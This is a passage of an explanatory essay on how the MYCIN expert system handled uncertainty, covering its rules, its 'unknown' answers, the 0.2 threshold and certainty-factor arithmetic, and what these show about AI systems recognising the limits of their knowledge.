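# What expert systems teach about an AI recognising the limits of its knowledge

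## What were expert systems, and why were they called brittle?

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge taken from human specialists. The phrase came into general use around 1975, and over the following decade researchers built such programs for fields including medicine, chemistry, electronics and tax advice. The good ones performed about as well as specialists. But critics and many builders recognised early that even these programs, when given a case from outside their field, would usually still give advice in the same confident form. Researchers did not know then whether anyone could build a program that detects where its knowledge ends, and the question is open again with language models.

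The best-documented example is MYCIN, a medical program begun at Stanford University in 1972. Its builders described its mechanisms, tests and failures in unusual detail.

### MYCIN and its rules

MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the builders' 1984 retrospective, explains that a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify a bacterium from a sample. A very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the doctor has to choose a drug on partial evidence: how the organism reacts to a stain, what shape it has, whether it grows without oxygen, and where in the body the sample came from. Many doctors chose badly. The chapter cites a 1972 study of a community hospital in which a panel of experts judged 13% of the antimicrobial treatments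 rational and 66% clearly irrational.

MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. At first the team, which included the medical student Edward Shortliffe, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen, wanted only to monitor prescriptions and print a warning about bad ones. They soon realised that to spot a bad prescription, a program would need most of what a specialist knows about good ones, so they decided to build a consultant instead. Shortliffe described a working version with 200 rules in a 1974 dissertation, and by 1978 it had almost 500. That year the team retired the medical knowledge. MYCIN's advice had matched that of specialists in tests, but the team never tried the program on a hospital ward. Its reasoning machinery remained in use under the name EMYCIN ("essential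 MYCIN"), and researchers refilled it with knowledge of lung-function tests, electronics and other subjects.

They could do that because MYCIN kept its knowledge base, the stored rules and facts about infections, separate from its inference engine, the general program that applied the rules to a patient. Nearly all the medical reasoning was in rules of the form IF these conditions hold, THEN draw this conclusion. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints a typical rule in both code and English. Paraphrased, the rule is that if the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold the dye in a standard stain), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.6, which is MYCIN's measure, on a scale from -1 to 1, of how far the evidence supports the conclusion.

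To run a consultation with a few hundred such rules, a program has to decide which to try and in what order. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works back to the facts that would establish it. Shortliffe describes the first steps in *Details of the Consultation System*. The top rule concerns treatment: if the patient has an organism that requires therapy, draw up a list of suitable drugs and pick the best. At the start the program has no information about whether there is such an organism, so it searches for rules that could establish this. It finds one saying that an organism associated with significant disease requires therapy, then asks the doctor whether the laboratory has grown any organisms.

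If there is one, the program needs to establish whether that organism is significant. Under one of its several rules for this, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant, so the program needs to know where the sample came from. No rule can infer the site of a culture, so the chain stops there and the program asks the doctor on the terminal. If the doctor types "blood", the program finds blood on its stored list of sterile sites, concludes that the organism is probably significant, and passes that conclusion back up the chain to the decision about therapy.

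The doctor therefore sees only questions that a rule calls for, and answers in single words or set phrases. Anything about the patient that no rule mentions never enters the consultation.

### What McCarthy meant by brittle

The computer scientist John McCarthy had been arguing since 1958 that programs needed common sense. In his lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), he granted that expert systems often performed very impressively in their specialised fields. But he called them "brittle" because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers originally intended and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

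These are different faults, though people often confuse them, and they affect different people. Difficulty of extension is a problem for the builders, who spend time and money on it and generally know about it. MYCIN's record here is mixed. Adding a rule was easy, because the program automatically indexed each new rule under the fact it helped to establish and used it in consultations from then on. The team also managed to add viruses and fungi when they extended the program to meningitis. Deeper changes were harder. McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN could not treat patients as objects to compare, so it would have been hard to modify the program to learn from experience. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the builders' retrospective, reports that they abandoned the framework for some later medical programs because adapting it would have meant rethinking every part.

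Failure to recognise limits is a problem for whoever relies on the advice, and that person may not know the problem exists. Making a program easier to extend does not solve it. A program with 500 rules covers more cases than one with 200, but it still has limits, and the extra 300 rules about infections do not show where those limits are. A program that nobody could extend would be safe to use if it reliably declined every case it was not built for. The second half of McCarthy's definition is therefore the part that bears on whether a system can tell when to decline a case.

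### Three kinds of ignorance

"Not knowing" covers several situations, and MYCIN was good at one of them.

The first kind of uncertainty is about which of the answers known to the system is right. Van Melle reproduces parts of a consultation about a 55-year-old man with a gram-negative rod growing in his blood, which the laboratory had not yet identified. After about fifty questions, MYCIN listed four candidates: *E. coli*, *Klebsiella*, *Enterobacter* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. It then recommended one drug, gentamicin, which would act against all four. MYCIN could choose a treatment without working out which bacterium the man had, because it had a list of the plausible ones and could pick a drug that covered them.

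A knowledge gap is a missing fact or rule within the field the system is meant to cover. McCarthy's example is Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. A doctor who typed in the name of the bacterium would get the reply "unrecognized response", which would signal the gap only to someone who already suspected the right answer. A doctor who did not suspect it would go through the usual questions, and MYCIN could name only organisms already on its list. Gaps could also be subtler than a missing name. According to *Major Lessons*, the list had 120 organisms, but only 25 had rules linking them explicitly to evidence. The program could identify the others through tables of their properties or earlier cultures from the same patient.

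An out-of-scope case belongs to a field the system was not built to handle. The early MYCIN, for example, did not consider viruses. A doctor might have consulted it about a patient whose fever came from a virus and whose blood sample had picked up a stray bacterium on the way to the laboratory. The program had rules about contaminated samples, so it might well have dismissed the bacterium and advised no treatment, or it might have recommended an antibiotic. Either way, the doctor would not have learned that the program could not consider this kind of illness. McCarthy's own test was also an out-of-scope case, in which MYCIN recommended only an antibiotic for cholera.

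The line between a gap and an out-of-scope case is not always sharp, since it depends on what the builders claimed to cover, but the distinction mattered to the experts who judged MYCIN. McCarthy asked them whether it would be appropriate to sell the program to doctors for their own microcomputers. Some were worried about gaps, and thought selling it would be fine as long as there was a way to keep it current with new tests, diseases and drugs. Others thought it was not even close to usable except as an experiment, because it could not recognise its own limitations, and updates would not have fixed that.

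### Why doubt about the list does not reveal what is missing from it

The program handled the blood infection sensibly but could not handle the virus. This may seem odd, since a system that can report uncertainty should presumably be able to report high uncertainty in an unfamiliar case.

MYCIN's numbers could reflect doubt only about the items on its list. They came from rules, each of which tested only its own conditions. The *Bacteroides* rule checked stain, shape and oxygen. If all three matched, it added the same support for *Bacteroides* even when the patient was dying of something else. A case outside the list could therefore produce a clear winner rather than low or evenly spread scores. Nearly equal scores for two organisms showed that the program was uncertain between them, but there might be no sign in the scores that the true answer was missing from the list.

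Later work on machine learning, where programs learn from examples instead of from rules that experts supply, arrived at a similar division. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a learned model by default returns a prediction for any input, and they distinguish two reasons to withhold one. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot determine the right answer from the features it has, for instance because examples of two classes overlap. Novelty rejection applies when the new case is too unlike the training examples. A designer can detect ambiguity by examining the model's output and its confidence, but has to detect novelty by comparing the case itself with the training examples, which can be done before the model makes any prediction.

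The match with expert systems is imperfect, because Hendrickx and colleagues also count a model of the wrong form as ambiguity, though it looks more like a knowledge gap. The comparison still shows what MYCIN lacked. MYCIN had no training cases to compare a new patient with, so anything like a novelty check would have needed a description of the patients its rules were meant for, which the program did not contain. Its builders did have one in mind. *Major Lessons* lists a "closed world" among the conditions for using their method, meaning a bounded vocabulary that still covers everything the problem might involve. That condition is sensible, but people had to check it themselves, both when they chose the problem and each time a doctor used the program for a patient.

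The same chapter acknowledges that the remedy would be hard. It distinguishes uncertainty caused by faulty or missing data, by faulty or missing rules, and by a conceptual framework that lacks the necessary concepts. Overlapping evidence can make up for a few bad data points or missing rules. But the builders saw "no hope at present" of smoothly correcting an inappropriate framework. They expected to be slow to discover corrections for such deep limitations, because it is always tempting to add a few more rules first.

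### Abstention, coverage and calibration

The obvious response for a system that has reached its limit is to abstain, which means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or cannot be determined. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), lists human values as one ground for abstaining, alongside the question and the model's abilities. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), separates abstention from refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. This narrower sense is the one that fits MYCIN's problem, because refusing to discuss poisons, for example, doesn't show that a program recognises what it doesn't know.

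Abstaining is useful only in moderation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) pairs coverage, the share of questions a system chooses to answer, with the error rate among those answers. Suppose a diagnostic program receives 100 cases and answers 60, getting 54 right and 6 wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its error rate is 10% (6 of 60). Answering every case would raise its coverage to 100%, but it might get 30 wrong, tripling the error rate. If it declined every case, it would make no mistakes but be useless. Most systems decline when their confidence falls below a set threshold. Raising the threshold makes a system reject more cases, so whoever sets it has to balance rejections against errors (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025).

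A confidence threshold is reliable only to the extent that the program is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that prove correct. If the program in the example attached 90% confidence to each of its 60 answers, it was well calibrated, since 54 of them were correct. Suppose it then sees 20 more patients, whose diseases are outside its field but whose test results resemble familiar ones. It answers all 20 with the same 90% confidence and gets them all wrong. It has now answered 80 of 120 cases, so its coverage has risen from 60% to 67%, but only 54 of those 80 answers, or 67.5%, are correct, while its stated confidence is still 90%. The first 100 cases would not have revealed this problem, because none of them came from outside the field.

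The problem is wider for language models, because they accept questions on any subject. Kirichenko and colleagues note that these include questions that are vague, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) describes brittleness as a main criticism of expert systems and sets out to test language models for it.

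## How did MYCIN deal with what it did not know?

MYCIN's builders expected doctors to consult it with incomplete information, because the laboratory results that would settle a case were usually still a day or two away. They gave the program several ways to work without those results. Most of these dealt well with uncertainty about which of the answers it knew was right, and some also reduced the effect of gaps in its knowledge. The builders relied on people to rule out cases beyond its scope before a consultation began.

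### Questions with a limited set of answers

MYCIN asked doctors questions instead of letting them describe their patients in their own words. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that the builders wanted to avoid having to make a computer understand ordinary language or teach doctors a special language for entering data.

In 1975 MYCIN had 65 "clinical parameters", Shortliffe's term for the attributes it could record about a patient, culture, organism or drug. Each had a specification of acceptable answers, which might be yes or no, a number, an item from a stored list or, for some parameters, anything. The program checked every reply against this specification, then against a dictionary of synonyms, and then for spelling mistakes, so that "BLOD" became "BLOOD". If the reply still did not match, the program reported that it did not recognise it, displayed sample answers and asked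 again.

This worked for typing slips and differences of wording, but it was little help when MYCIN lacked the relevant knowledge. The doctor could see from the message that a term was missing, but had to pick a listed term or answer "unknown" to continue, and either way the new information stayed out of the consultation. The program also checked answers one at a time, without testing whether they made sense together. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN accepted amniotic fluid, the fluid around a foetus, when McCarthy mischievously gave it as the site of a culture from a male patient.

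A case outside MYCIN's scope may not trigger the message, because a doctor can report the age, temperature and blood culture of someone with a viral illness using only listed terms. Shortliffe recognised that the parameters could describe a patient completely only if they covered everything clinically relevant, which he called "a dubious assumption at present".

Doctors could also get irritated that they couldn't volunteer facts. The builders experimented with a program that read written case descriptions, but it missed many of the facts in them. They also argued that volunteered facts were logically unnecessary, because MYCIN eventually asked about everything it was programmed to treat as relevant. But MYCIN could ask only about facts that appeared in its rules, and in a case the builders did not anticipate, the fact that matters most may not appear in any rule.

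MYCIN did not always ask even about facts that appeared in its rules. The builders thought the program would look foolish if it asked about rare signs for no apparent reason, so they wrote some rules to apply only after other rules had produced evidence for the same conclusion. For example, it asked about the skin lesions typical of a *Pseudomonas* infection only if it already had evidence of *Pseudomonas*, so the lesions could only add to existing evidence.

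### "Unknown" as an answer

A doctor who did not have a piece of information MYCIN asked for could type "unknown". The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows this in a 1978 session about a real Stanford patient, a 34-year-old man with signs of meningitis. (His doctors did not use the program to choose his treatment.) The laboratory had seen no organism in a smear of his spinal fluid. The user answered "unknown" for his blood glucose, for two measures of his white blood cells, and for whether he had neurological signs pointing to one part of the nervous system. The program carried on and recommended a pair of antibiotics after 43 questions.

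When MYCIN lacked a fact that a laboratory could supply, such as an organism's identity, it asked the doctor first and tried to infer the answer from its rules only if the doctor did not know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried its rules first and asked the doctor only if the rules did not settle the question. If both methods failed, the value stayed unknown, and MYCIN ignored any rule that needed it.

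When MYCIN lacked a fact that a rule needed, it ignored the rule rather than treating the fact as false. It filled in a usual value only if the builders had written a rule telling it to do so once everything else had failed. Ignoring a rule often did little harm because the evidence overlapped. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is. The doctor could also come back when more results had arrived. The program stored the earlier answers, so the doctor only had to redo those affected by the new information.

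A doctor who was unsure of an answer could attach a number from -10 to 10 to it instead of replying "unknown". In an example from Shortliffe, the program asks whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs, and the doctor replies clumps (6), chains (3), pairs (-8). This gives the program much more information than "unknown" would.

MYCIN's rules could test whether a value was known. One rule applied only when the identity of an organism was not known with certainty. It compared the organism with earlier ones from the same patient, and if their stain and shape matched, it treated this as weak evidence that they were the same organism. MYCIN could therefore represent that the value of a listed parameter was unknown, but it had no way to represent that a parameter was missing from the list.

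### Trying every relevant rule

Few of MYCIN's rules reached a conclusion with certainty, so stopping at the first one that succeeded would have been risky. The program tried all the rules that bore on a question and accumulated evidence for and against each possible answer. It took shortcuts only when they were safe, for example when a condition of a rule was already false or when a chain of fully certain rules had established the answer. *Major Lessons* calls this an inherently cautious strategy, appropriate for medicine but not for every field.

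MYCIN cautiously searched through every relevant rule, so finding one candidate did not make it overlook evidence for a second. This helped with uncertainty among known answers, and to some extent with gaps, but the search could find only what someone had put into the rules. The builders point out that MYCIN would have reached the same diagnoses by going down its list of 120 organisms and checking the evidence for each.

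An organism could be on MYCIN's list even though the program knew little about how to identify it. Only 25 of the listed organisms had rules linking them explicitly to evidence, so for most of them MYCIN had little to ask about. For the others, it relied on earlier cultures and on its tables. One rule, for example, looked up the bacteria that usually enter the body by a given route and kept those whose stain, shape and need for oxygen matched the organism in the sample. The tables also recorded which drugs worked against each organism, so MYCIN could often recommend drugs for an infection it was poorly equipped to diagnose.

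### The 0.2 threshold

As MYCIN tried its rules, it kept a certainty factor for each candidate value of a parameter. Its builders chose 0.2 as the cutoff for enough evidence to act on. A parameter counted as known if its best-supported value scored above 0.2, and as not known otherwise. A condition in a rule also had to score above 0.2 to count as satisfied.

MYCIN could treat a fact as "known" on weak evidence. In one exchange that van Melle reproduces, the program reports that it has established that the identity of an organism is known. When the user asks how, it replies that the user had not been sure of the identity, so it had used a rule, which concluded that the organism was a group A streptococcus with a certainty factor of 0.29. MYCIN's phrase for evidence of that strength was "weakly suggestive".

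The threshold had two practical purposes. A conclusion can be no stronger than the rule's weakest condition, so if a rule has three conditions and the evidence for the first is only 0.1, investigating the other two is of little use. Without a threshold the program would still do so, perhaps asking the doctor several more questions. The threshold also kept the program from treating a very sick patient for nearly every disease, since such a patient shows a little evidence for almost all of them. The builders chose 0.2 by trial and later called it arbitrary.

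It became controversial in February 1976, when Victor Yu was writing the rules for meningitis. Yu gave some of them certainty factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, below the level at which a conclusion counted as known. Such rules could matter only in combination. Under MYCIN's arithmetic, two rules of 0.1 for the same organism combine to 0.19, just below the threshold, and three combine to 0.27, which is above it.

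*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the builders' history of certainty factors, reprints the electronic messages that followed. William Clancey, then a student on the project, wrote on 27 February that he did not understand "how a bit of EVIDENCE could be NOTKNOWN". He argued that if a finding was informative, the conclusion should count. If the conclusion counted only with further findings, the person writing the rule should include them in the same rule.

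Clancey also worried, on medical grounds, that a program that scored each finding separately could miss a warning that a case was unusual. A doctor who saw six findings that did not belong together would stop and ask how they came to occur in one patient. The program would add up the six small scores and might pass the threshold, because the oddness of the combination would not affect the total.

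Yu replied two days later that he had kept the findings separate because he believed they were independent, and because this covered subtle clinical situations he would otherwise have missed. He had taken the 0.2 cutoff from elsewhere in the program, was surprised at the furor, and was happy to use another number. By 1 March Clancey had no problem with the cutoff "per se", but thought there was a general problem with rules that interact. He illustrated it in a memo with three rules about whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain counted slightly for rain (0.1), as did a cloudy sky (0.1), and summer counted heavily against it (-0.9). On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the program's method gave -0.71, strong evidence against rain. Clancey's own estimate was 0.5 in favour, because he didn't expect clouds or such a forecast in summer, so they meant much more then.

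The memo allows weak rules if their findings have no special significance in combination, and Yu claimed that his rules met this condition. Clancey was still wary of calling them evidence. He asked how something too weak to yield an acceptable conclusion could be definite enough to sort into three grades.

The builders eventually answered that the threshold had never been part of the theory of certainty factors. It was a device to shorten consultations, and people should not read more into it. That is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency. It also means that the label "not known" did not show why a parameter had fallen below the threshold. The doctor might have had no data, the evidence might have been weak or conflicting, or nobody might ever have written a rule about it. Someone who wanted MYCIN to decline cases outside its knowledge therefore could not have relied on this label.

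### Treating several organisms at once

Once the program had its candidates, it listed the organisms to treat. The list included very likely organisms and less likely ones whose presence would significantly affect the choice of drug. For the man with meningitis, it had four bacteria: *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *Diplococcus pneumoniae*. The smear had shown nothing, so all four came from clinical evidence alone.

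MYCIN considered *Pseudomonas* partly because the man had serious burns. Its builders deliberately left several other organisms that can infect burns out of the rule. They gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is aggressive, often fatal and resistant to most common antibiotics, so failing to treat it would be an especially serious mistake.

To then choose drugs, the program used a list for each organism that gave the probability of each drug working against it in the laboratory, based on samples from Stanford's hospital. For *Pseudomonas*, the probability was 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. The program picked the best drug for each organism, looked for drugs that could treat more than one, and checked for reasons not to give them, such as allergies. In this case it recommended ampicillin and gentamicin, which together covered all four bacteria. When the user asked for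 an alternative without ampicillin, it offered gentamicin with penicillin.

MYCIN's best method for handling uncertainty among the bacteria on its list was probably to choose drugs that covered all the likely ones. A drug chosen for four listed bacteria might also, by luck, work against an unlisted one. The method could not help a patient whose illness was not bacterial.

MYCIN's recommendations could cover only the 120 organisms on its list, but they were varied enough to hide this limit. Even if the program never covered more than six organisms at a time, the list allowed over a billion combinations. Under the 1975 form of its top rule, the program either recommended drugs for the organisms that needed treatment or told the doctor that the patient did not require therapy. The rule had no third outcome for a patient the program was not equipped to judge.

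### Choosing suitable problems

The builders' main protection against out-of-scope cases was to choose the problem carefully before writing any rules. Looking back on MYCIN and the later systems that used its machinery, *Major Lessons* gives six criteria, most of which a suitable problem should meet:

- The task is classification, in which hypotheses from a predefined list explain the data.
- The program analyses one snapshot of the data, without having to revise its hypotheses as new results keep arriving.
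- The problem is hard enough that practitioners often turn to textbooks or experts.
- Experts need some time to solve it, but not dozens of hours.
- The field is narrow enough for people to build and refine a knowledge base in a reasonable time.
- The problem has a "closed world", with a bounded and reasonably small vocabulary.

The third and fourth criteria are about whether a program would be worth having, and the others mostly limit what it could be ignorant of. MYCIN's builders took the criteria seriously enough to exclude part of its job from the ordinary rules. Choosing a combination of drugs means satisfying several requirements at once, which is not a classification task, so they wrote specialised procedures for it.

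The criteria are harder to apply to patients than to projects. A builder can decide that a program will cover bacterial infections of the blood, but a doctor with a feverish patient may not yet know whether the infection is bacterial, and may be consulting the program partly to find out. MYCIN's opening instructions stated that it was "understood" that the user had a patient who might have an infection. The user had to decide whether the patient fitted that scope.

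### What WHY and HOW could explain

Doctors could inspect some of the program's reasoning. When MYCIN asked a question, they could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. In the meningitis consultation, it asked whether the man had caught the infection in hospital. When the user typed WHY, the program listed what it had already established: he had meningitis, the stain had shown no organisms, the infection was bacterial, he had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than ten days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, there would be evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5) and some others.

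The user then typed HOW to ask how the program had established that the infection was bacterial, and the program listed seven rules with the strength of the evidence from each. When the user asked how it had established that the patient was more than ten days old, it replied that the user had given the patient's age as 34. Typing WHY a second time in a row moved the explanation one step up the chain of goals, towards the decision about treatment.

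*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. As it worked, the program recorded every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for each goal, and the condition at which any rule failed. It searched down this record to answer HOW and up it to answer WHY, then translated the relevant rules into English.

MYCIN had to do more work to explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, because it kept no record of rules it had never tried. It searched its knowledge base for rules that could have led to that conclusion and reported what had blocked them. For example, when a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN found a rule that could have identified streptococcus and explained that the rule required a round organism, and this one was not round.

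These answers could expose a mistyped fact or a rule that did not suit the patient, and an expert reading a rule might notice that it lacked a condition. They were less helpful about the reasons behind a rule. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes such rules as a condensed form of underlying models of disease, which the builders had not stored. For instance, one rule advised against tetracycline for young children. The reason is that their bones and teeth are still developing, but the rule mentioned only the drug and the patient's age. MYCIN could not supply such reasons, which let a doctor judge whether a rule holds for an unusual patient.

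MYCIN also could not explain the absence of a rule. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that its answers could describe only what the system had done and what facts it had. It could explain why it had rejected streptococcus because it had a rule about streptococcus that had failed at a particular condition. If nobody had entered any rules about an illness, MYCIN had no failed condition to report, and its explanation of the diagnosis it did reach would look just as complete.

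## What did certainty factors measure, and why did they not reveal ignorance?

As the *Bacteroides* rule showed, MYCIN's scores could stay high when a patient's illness was outside its knowledge. A certainty factor (CF) measured how much a piece of evidence should change someone's belief in a conclusion, not how well MYCIN's knowledge fitted the patient.

### A measure of change

MYCIN's builders needed numbers to represent uncertainty because the doctors who supplied its rules hedged, saying that a finding "suggests" a diagnosis or "lends credence to" it. The rules in DENDRAL, the earlier chemistry program, had all been stated without qualification. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that the team first planned to combine ordinary probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule needs figures for how common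 each disease is and how often each finding occurs with it, and good figures were scarce.

Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, still wanted certainty factors tied to probability theory. He asked whether the team was modelling how expert doctors think or how they ought to think. The team answered that they were doing neither. They wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could follow.

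The model that Shortliffe and Buchanan published in 1975 used two scores, each running from 0 to 1. The measure of belief (MB) was for evidence supporting a hypothesis, and the measure of disbelief (MD) was for evidence against it. The certainty factor was MB minus MD. For a single piece of supporting evidence, MD is 0, and the definition comes to

CF = (P(h|e) - P(h)) / (1 - P(h))

Here P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h|e) is its probability afterwards. The denominator is the initial doubt, so the CF is the share of that doubt that the evidence removes. If a stain result raises the probability of an organism from 0.2 to 0.6, it removes 0.4 of the initial doubt of 0.8, and the CF is 0.5. For evidence against a hypothesis, the fall in probability is divided by the starting probability, so a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a CF of -0.5.

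The formula shows that a CF leaves out the starting probability. A CF of 0.5 can mean a rise from 0.02 to 0.51, or from 0.9 to 0.95. When the starting probability is very small, the CF is close to the final probability, which is probably why so many people read one as the other. The builders justified ignoring starting probabilities by arguing that, with many organisms competing, each one starts out unlikely. But they used the same model for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must start at 0.5 or higher.

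Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), argued that researchers had repeatedly confused changes in belief with belief itself, and MYCIN was one of their two examples. The confusion affected how experts supplied the numbers. Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986), reports that the early MYCIN team used questions like "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?" Suppose an expert thinks a disease is 60% likely, and learning E makes no difference. The expert would answer 0.6, but the correct certainty factor is 0. A rule with a certainty factor of 0.6 would then add strong support for the disease whenever E was present.

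Heckerman suggested asking the expert to imagine that the hypothesis has a 50% probability, and then to say what its probability would be given the evidence. Under one of his probabilistic readings of CFs, an answer of 80% converts to a CF of 0.6. The MYCIN team had no such procedure, and some of its members were not sure they wanted one. In the 1976 exchange about Victor Yu's meningitis rules, Jan Aikins worried that if the team defined CFs at all rigorously, experts elsewhere would disagree with them and refuse to use the program. Yu thought it was an advantage to invite disagreement, because outsiders could then criticise the rules.

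### Combining the numbers

When two rules supported the same organism with CFs of x and y, MYCIN combined the CFs as x + y - xy. CFs of 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.7, because the first rule leaves 0.6 of the doubt and the second removes half of that. MYCIN combined the CFs of two rules against an organism in the same way, with the signs reversed.

When the conclusion of one rule was a condition of another, MYCIN multiplied the certainty factor (CF) of that conclusion by the CF of the second rule. Heckerman's later overview, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of a rule that chest pain and shortness of breath indicate a heart attack, with a CF of 0.9. The patient is grimacing, which supports chest pain at 0.7, and clutching his throat, which supports shortness of breath at 0.9. The program takes the lower value, 0.7, and multiplies it by the rule's CF of 0.9 to get 0.63 for a heart attack.

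If the evidence counted against a condition, MYCIN set the product to zero, so the rule had no effect. This discards information. Heckerman's example is a rule that extroverts tend to do social work. Learning that someone likes solo backpacking trips lowers the belief that they are an extrovert, which should also lower the belief that they do social work, but MYCIN's method leaves that second belief unchanged. In medicine, a patient could lack the usual signs of a disease without the disease losing any support, unless someone had written a separate rule about their absence. The experts wrote few rules with negative CFs. The builders suspected this was because people naturally state evidence in positive terms.

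MYCIN originally kept a running MB and a running MD for each conclusion, and subtracted the MD from the MB to get the CF. If eight or nine rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 all supported one organism, the MB would reach about 0.999. A single opposing rule that raised the MD to 0.8 would then bring the CF down to 0.199, just under the 0.2 threshold at which MYCIN counted a conclusion as known. One contrary finding could therefore outweigh any number of favourable ones, and the builders say that this occasionally led the program to wrong inferences.

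In about 1977 Bill van Melle changed the function for combining CFs of opposite sign to

(x + y) / (1 - min(|x|, |y|))

where the bars mean that the sign is ignored. The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99. The new function also let the program store one number for each conclusion instead of two, and the order in which the evidence arrived still made no difference to the total.

The revision suited cases where one stray finding contradicts a lot of good evidence. In Clancey's umbrella example, it moved the result from -0.71 to -0.88, further from Clancey's own estimate of 0.5.

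### How weak, repeated and conflicting evidence added up

If ten rules each give slight support, 0.2, to the same organism, their combined CF is about 0.89, because each rule leaves 80% of the remaining doubt and 0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11. The builders plotted curves of combined CFs and found that the total rose quickly towards 1 however weak the individual rules were. They considered damping the effect but never did, because it had not become a serious problem in infectious disease.

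A high total is correct if the ten findings are separate clues, because ten weak but independent pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. But a patient who is very ill with a disease the program does not cover may show all ten findings because of that one disease, and the total would still be 0.89.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when one observation triggers two rules for the same conclusion. If each rule contributes a CF of 0.6, MYCIN combines them into 0.6 + 0.6 - 0.36 = 0.84, although the doctor has learned only one thing. Heckerman's overview illustrates this with the Chernobyl disaster. Someone who hears on the radio, on television and in a newspaper that thousands have died will be fairly convinced, but less so after learning that all three reports came from one source. The CF model gives the same result whether or not the reports share a source.

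Shortliffe had seen the danger, and in his thesis he insisted that rule writers put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule. But MYCIN did not allow a rule whose main condition was "A or B or C", so rule writers were encouraged to write three rules instead. If the expert meant that any of three signs was worth 0.6 and a patient had all three, the program would reach 0.94. The builders noticed this in the mid-1970s and thought it would be easy to fix, but they left it alone because no clear need arose.

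If one piece of evidence gives a conclusion a certainty factor of +0.5 and another gives it -0.5, the two combine to 0, which is also the value for a conclusion with no evidence. A UT Austin teaching page on EMYCIN gives the meaning of 0 as "No information, or cancellation". A doctor would want to know which, because conflicting results are a reason to recheck the laboratory work, while missing results are a reason to order tests.

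The program once kept separate scores, which distinguished conflicting evidence (an MB of 0.5 and an MD of 0.5) from no evidence (0 and 0). The 1977 revision kept only the combined figure. Keeping both scores would have shown the doctor where the evidence conflicted, but it would not have revealed a gap in the knowledge base, because an organism that no rule covered had scores of 0 and 0, just like an organism whose test results had not arrived.

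### Adams finds probability underneath

The builders had presented CFs as an alternative to probability theory, but J. Barclay Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) that they had reinvented a good part of it. Adams derived most of MYCIN's rules for combining MBs and MDs from ordinary probability by assuming that the pieces of evidence were statistically independent, both in the whole population and within each of the groups of patients with and without the disease.

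This was a serious criticism, because those assumptions limit which numbers an expert can consistently give. Suppose a disease has a starting probability of 1 in 11, and one finding supports it with an MB of 0.7. Under the assumptions, the MB of a second supporting finding can be no more than about 0.04. An expert who gave it 0.5, which seems reasonable, would have implied a probability greater than 1. Nobody had warned the experts about this limit, and it is hard to see how they could have kept to it over hundreds of rules.

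Adams also showed that CFs could rank hypotheses in the wrong order. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The evidence removes half of the remaining doubt about the first, so its CF is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The second has a CF of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so it ranks higher even though it is less probable.

Those two hypotheses cannot be rivals, because their final probabilities add up to more than 1, but the problem also arises between rivals. If a test raises the probability of one organism from 50% to 55% and another from 10% to 40%, their CFs are 0.1 and 0.33. A doctor who read the CFs as probabilities would choose the less likely organism. Adams noted that equal starting probabilities would avoid the problem. The builders assumed something close to this, that every organism starts out unlikely. Their assumption is weakest when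 one organism is much more common than the rest.

Multiplying along a chain had no general justification either. If a finding makes an intermediate condition likely, and that condition makes a disease likely, multiplying the two probabilities is valid only in special circumstances, such as when every patient with the disease has the condition and every patient with the condition has the finding. MYCIN multiplied CFs rather than probabilities, which was not valid even in that case.

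Little of this surprised the team, because Shortliffe had made several of the same points in a long internal memo in January 1976, before Adams's paper appeared. In it, he described five other models and recommended seriously considering one that added starting probabilities. The team never implemented that model, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was already making excellent decisions. Some members also preferred asking experts for one number per rule, even if a sounder method needed two or more.

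### Heckerman's test of the definition

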